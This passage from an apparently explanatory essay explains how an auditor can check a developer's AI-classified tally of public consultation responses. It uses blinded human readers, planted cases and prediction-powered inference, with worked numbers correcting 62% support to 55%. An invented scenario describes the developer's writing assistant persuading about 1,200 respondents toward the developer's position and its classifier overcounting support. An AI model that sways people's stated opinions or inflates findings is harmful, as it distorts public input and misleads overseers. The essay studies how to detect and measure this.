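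3. Before anyone runs a tool, the auditor writes down the rules for classifying responses. They should settle common difficulties, such as responses that praise ethics but reject the rule. The auditor publishes a digital fingerprint of them, so that nobody can adjust them later.
4. A computer picks 500 responses at random. Two people classify each one without seeing any AI tool's answer or knowing about the 62%, and a third settles their disagreements. The auditor reports how often the first two disagreed.
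5. Whoever appoints the auditor adds 40 planted cases. Even a tool that classifies all of them correctly could have a true error rate of up to 7% on cases like them, at 95% confidence.
6. The auditor reports misses and false alarms together, because a tool that flags every response will never miss anything.
7. A named person who has read the evidence signs the report and has the authority to refuse.

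False alarms can take up most of the work when the auditor is looking for something rare. Suppose, as before, that 40 of the 20,000 respondents mention being talked into their answer by the assistant. A tool that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the others would flag 36 real cases and about 400 false ones. Reading them all would take about 14 and a half hours, instead of 670 for the full set. But reporting the number of flagged responses as a finding would overstate the problem more than tenfold.

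### Correcting the 62%

The readers' 500 classifications can also correct the tool's count for all 20,000 responses. Suppose they reverse the developer's tool 50 times where it had recorded support, and 15 times where it had not. The tool then overcounted support by 35 responses in 500, or 7 percentage points:

corrected support = 62% + (15 − 50) / 500 = 55%

The tool's 1,300 mistakes would account for about 33 of the 50 reversals. The other 17 or so are ordinary differences in reading, and about 15 similar differences in the opposite direction nearly cancel them out.

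To find the margin of error, score each response +1 if the readers changed it to support, −1 if they changed it away from support, and 0 if they left it alone. The average score is −0.07 and the average squared score is 65 / 500 = 0.13, so the variance is 0.13 − 0.07² = 0.125. Then

standard error = √(0.125 / 500) = 1.6 percentage points

and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 58%. It contains the correct figure of 55.5%, and it shows that a majority of the written responses support the rule, though a much smaller one than the developer reported.

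If the auditor had ignored the tool and counted only the 500 responses, the standard error would have been 2.2 points. Reducing it to 1.6 points without the tool would take nearly 1,000 responses. Even a biased tool can therefore cut the number of responses people have to read by about half, as long as they measure its bias.

AI researchers call the method prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) proved in *Prediction-Powered Inference* that it gives valid confidence intervals without any assumptions about the AI's accuracy. A less accurate AI only makes the interval wider. For averages and percentages, the formula is identical to an estimator that the statisticians Cassel, Särndal and Wretman published in 1976, so survey researchers have had fifty years to study its weaknesses. Mozer (2026) points out this equivalence in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, and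 Angelopoulos and colleagues also acknowledged the connection.

A later version gives the tool's answers less weight when they are less informative. With the figures above, the best weight is 0.76, which lowers the standard error from 1.6 to about 1.5 points. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for calculating beforehand how many responses people must read. In the invented case, people would have to read about 1,200 responses for a two-point margin of error, instead of the 2,400 or so needed without the tool's answers.

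The correction works only if the 500 responses are a random sample. If the developer left out the unclear ones, the correction would be close to zero. The auditor may deliberately read more of the unclear responses, where mistakes are more common, but must then give each of them less weight.

The tool must also stay the same throughout. Mozer warns that suppliers often update language models without notice. If the developer ran its tool in March and the auditor reran it on the sample in June, the measured errors might come from a different model. The auditor should therefore compare the readers' answers with the classifications saved in March.

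A single correction can also misstate differences between groups. For example, the tool might overcount support by 8.5 points among the 10,000 respondents who used the assistant and by 4.5 points among the rest, perhaps because it rates assisted prose as more agreeable.

| Respondents | Tool's figure | After one correction of 6.5 points | Correct figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the assistant | 70% | 63.5% | 61.5% |
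| Did not use it | 54% | 47.5% | 49.5% |
| Difference | 16 points | 16 points | 12 points |

The total would be right, but the auditor would overestimate the assistant's apparent influence by a third. Mozer shows that reading more responses doesn't reduce this kind of error. The auditor can fix it by calculating a separate correction for each group. With 250 readings in each group, the standard error of the difference would be about three points, so studying influence requires a larger sample than estimating only the total.

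Another weakness of the consultation is that the 20,000 people chose to respond and may not resemble the public. A developer that used an AI to predict what everyone else thinks would still have to survey some of the people who hadn't responded. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) explains that such predictions aren't trustworthy by themselves, and corrects them in the same way, using a smaller survey of real people.

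### Influence that the readers share

All these calculations treat the human readers' classifications as correct, but readers who regularly use the developer's assistant may share some of the tool's misreadings. If they shared 40% of those misreadings, they would correct only 3.9 of the 6.5 points, and the audit would put support at 58.1% instead of 55.5%. Having them read all 20,000 responses would make the auditor more confident in the estimate, but it would still be 2.6 points too high.

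Ghanem and Al-Bander's protocol treats a person who repeats a check as sharing no technology with the AI under audit. The person shares no software with it, but the experiments with biased writing assistants suggest that people who use the developer's AI every day are not fully independent of it.

The method also does not correct for the 1,200 respondents whom the assistant had persuaded, because any careful reader would classify their responses as support. It estimates the level of support in what people wrote, which is 55.5%, rather than the 49.5% there would have been without the assistant.

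The auditor could use old records to test its readers. Governments hold many consultation responses that officials classified before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The auditor could give its readers a few hundred of these, along with the original rules but not the original classifications. If the readers found noticeably more support than the officials did, the auditor would have reason to suspect the readers' judgment. The difference wouldn't be proof, since the officials may have been careless and some words have changed meaning. These records would be less useful for testing AI tools, which may have seen them in training.

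Old opinion surveys are a weaker remedy. The General Social Survey has recorded Americans' views since 1972, but its older rounds predate today's chatbots and have no question about whether a chatbot should raise ethical concerns unprompted. Old answers to a related question could help show that opinion had changed, but not that an AI had changed it. People may also have changed their minds for good reasons, including their experience of using a chatbot.

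The auditor could also recruit readers who seldom use AI. They would be less likely to have picked up its habits, but they may be older or dislike AI more than other people, and could misread responses in the opposite direction. A better test would have frequent and infrequent users classify the same 500 responses. If their totals differed by four points, the auditor should publish both, because the comparison wouldn't show which group is right. Close agreement would be reassuring, unless AI had also influenced the infrequent users through what they read and the people they talk to.

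The best way to measure the assistant's effect on respondents is an experiment, which the developer would have to plan before the consultation. The developer could invite 2,000 people at random and ask half to answer before consulting any AI and the other half to discuss the rule with the assistant first. In the invented case, the assistant moved 1,200 of its 10,000 users, or 12%. An experiment of this size would almost certainly detect a difference that large, since the standard error would be about 2.2 percentage points. Some people would ignore the instructions, which would make the effect look smaller than it was. The experiment would also measure only the effect of one conversation, since people in both halves might already have used the assistant for years.
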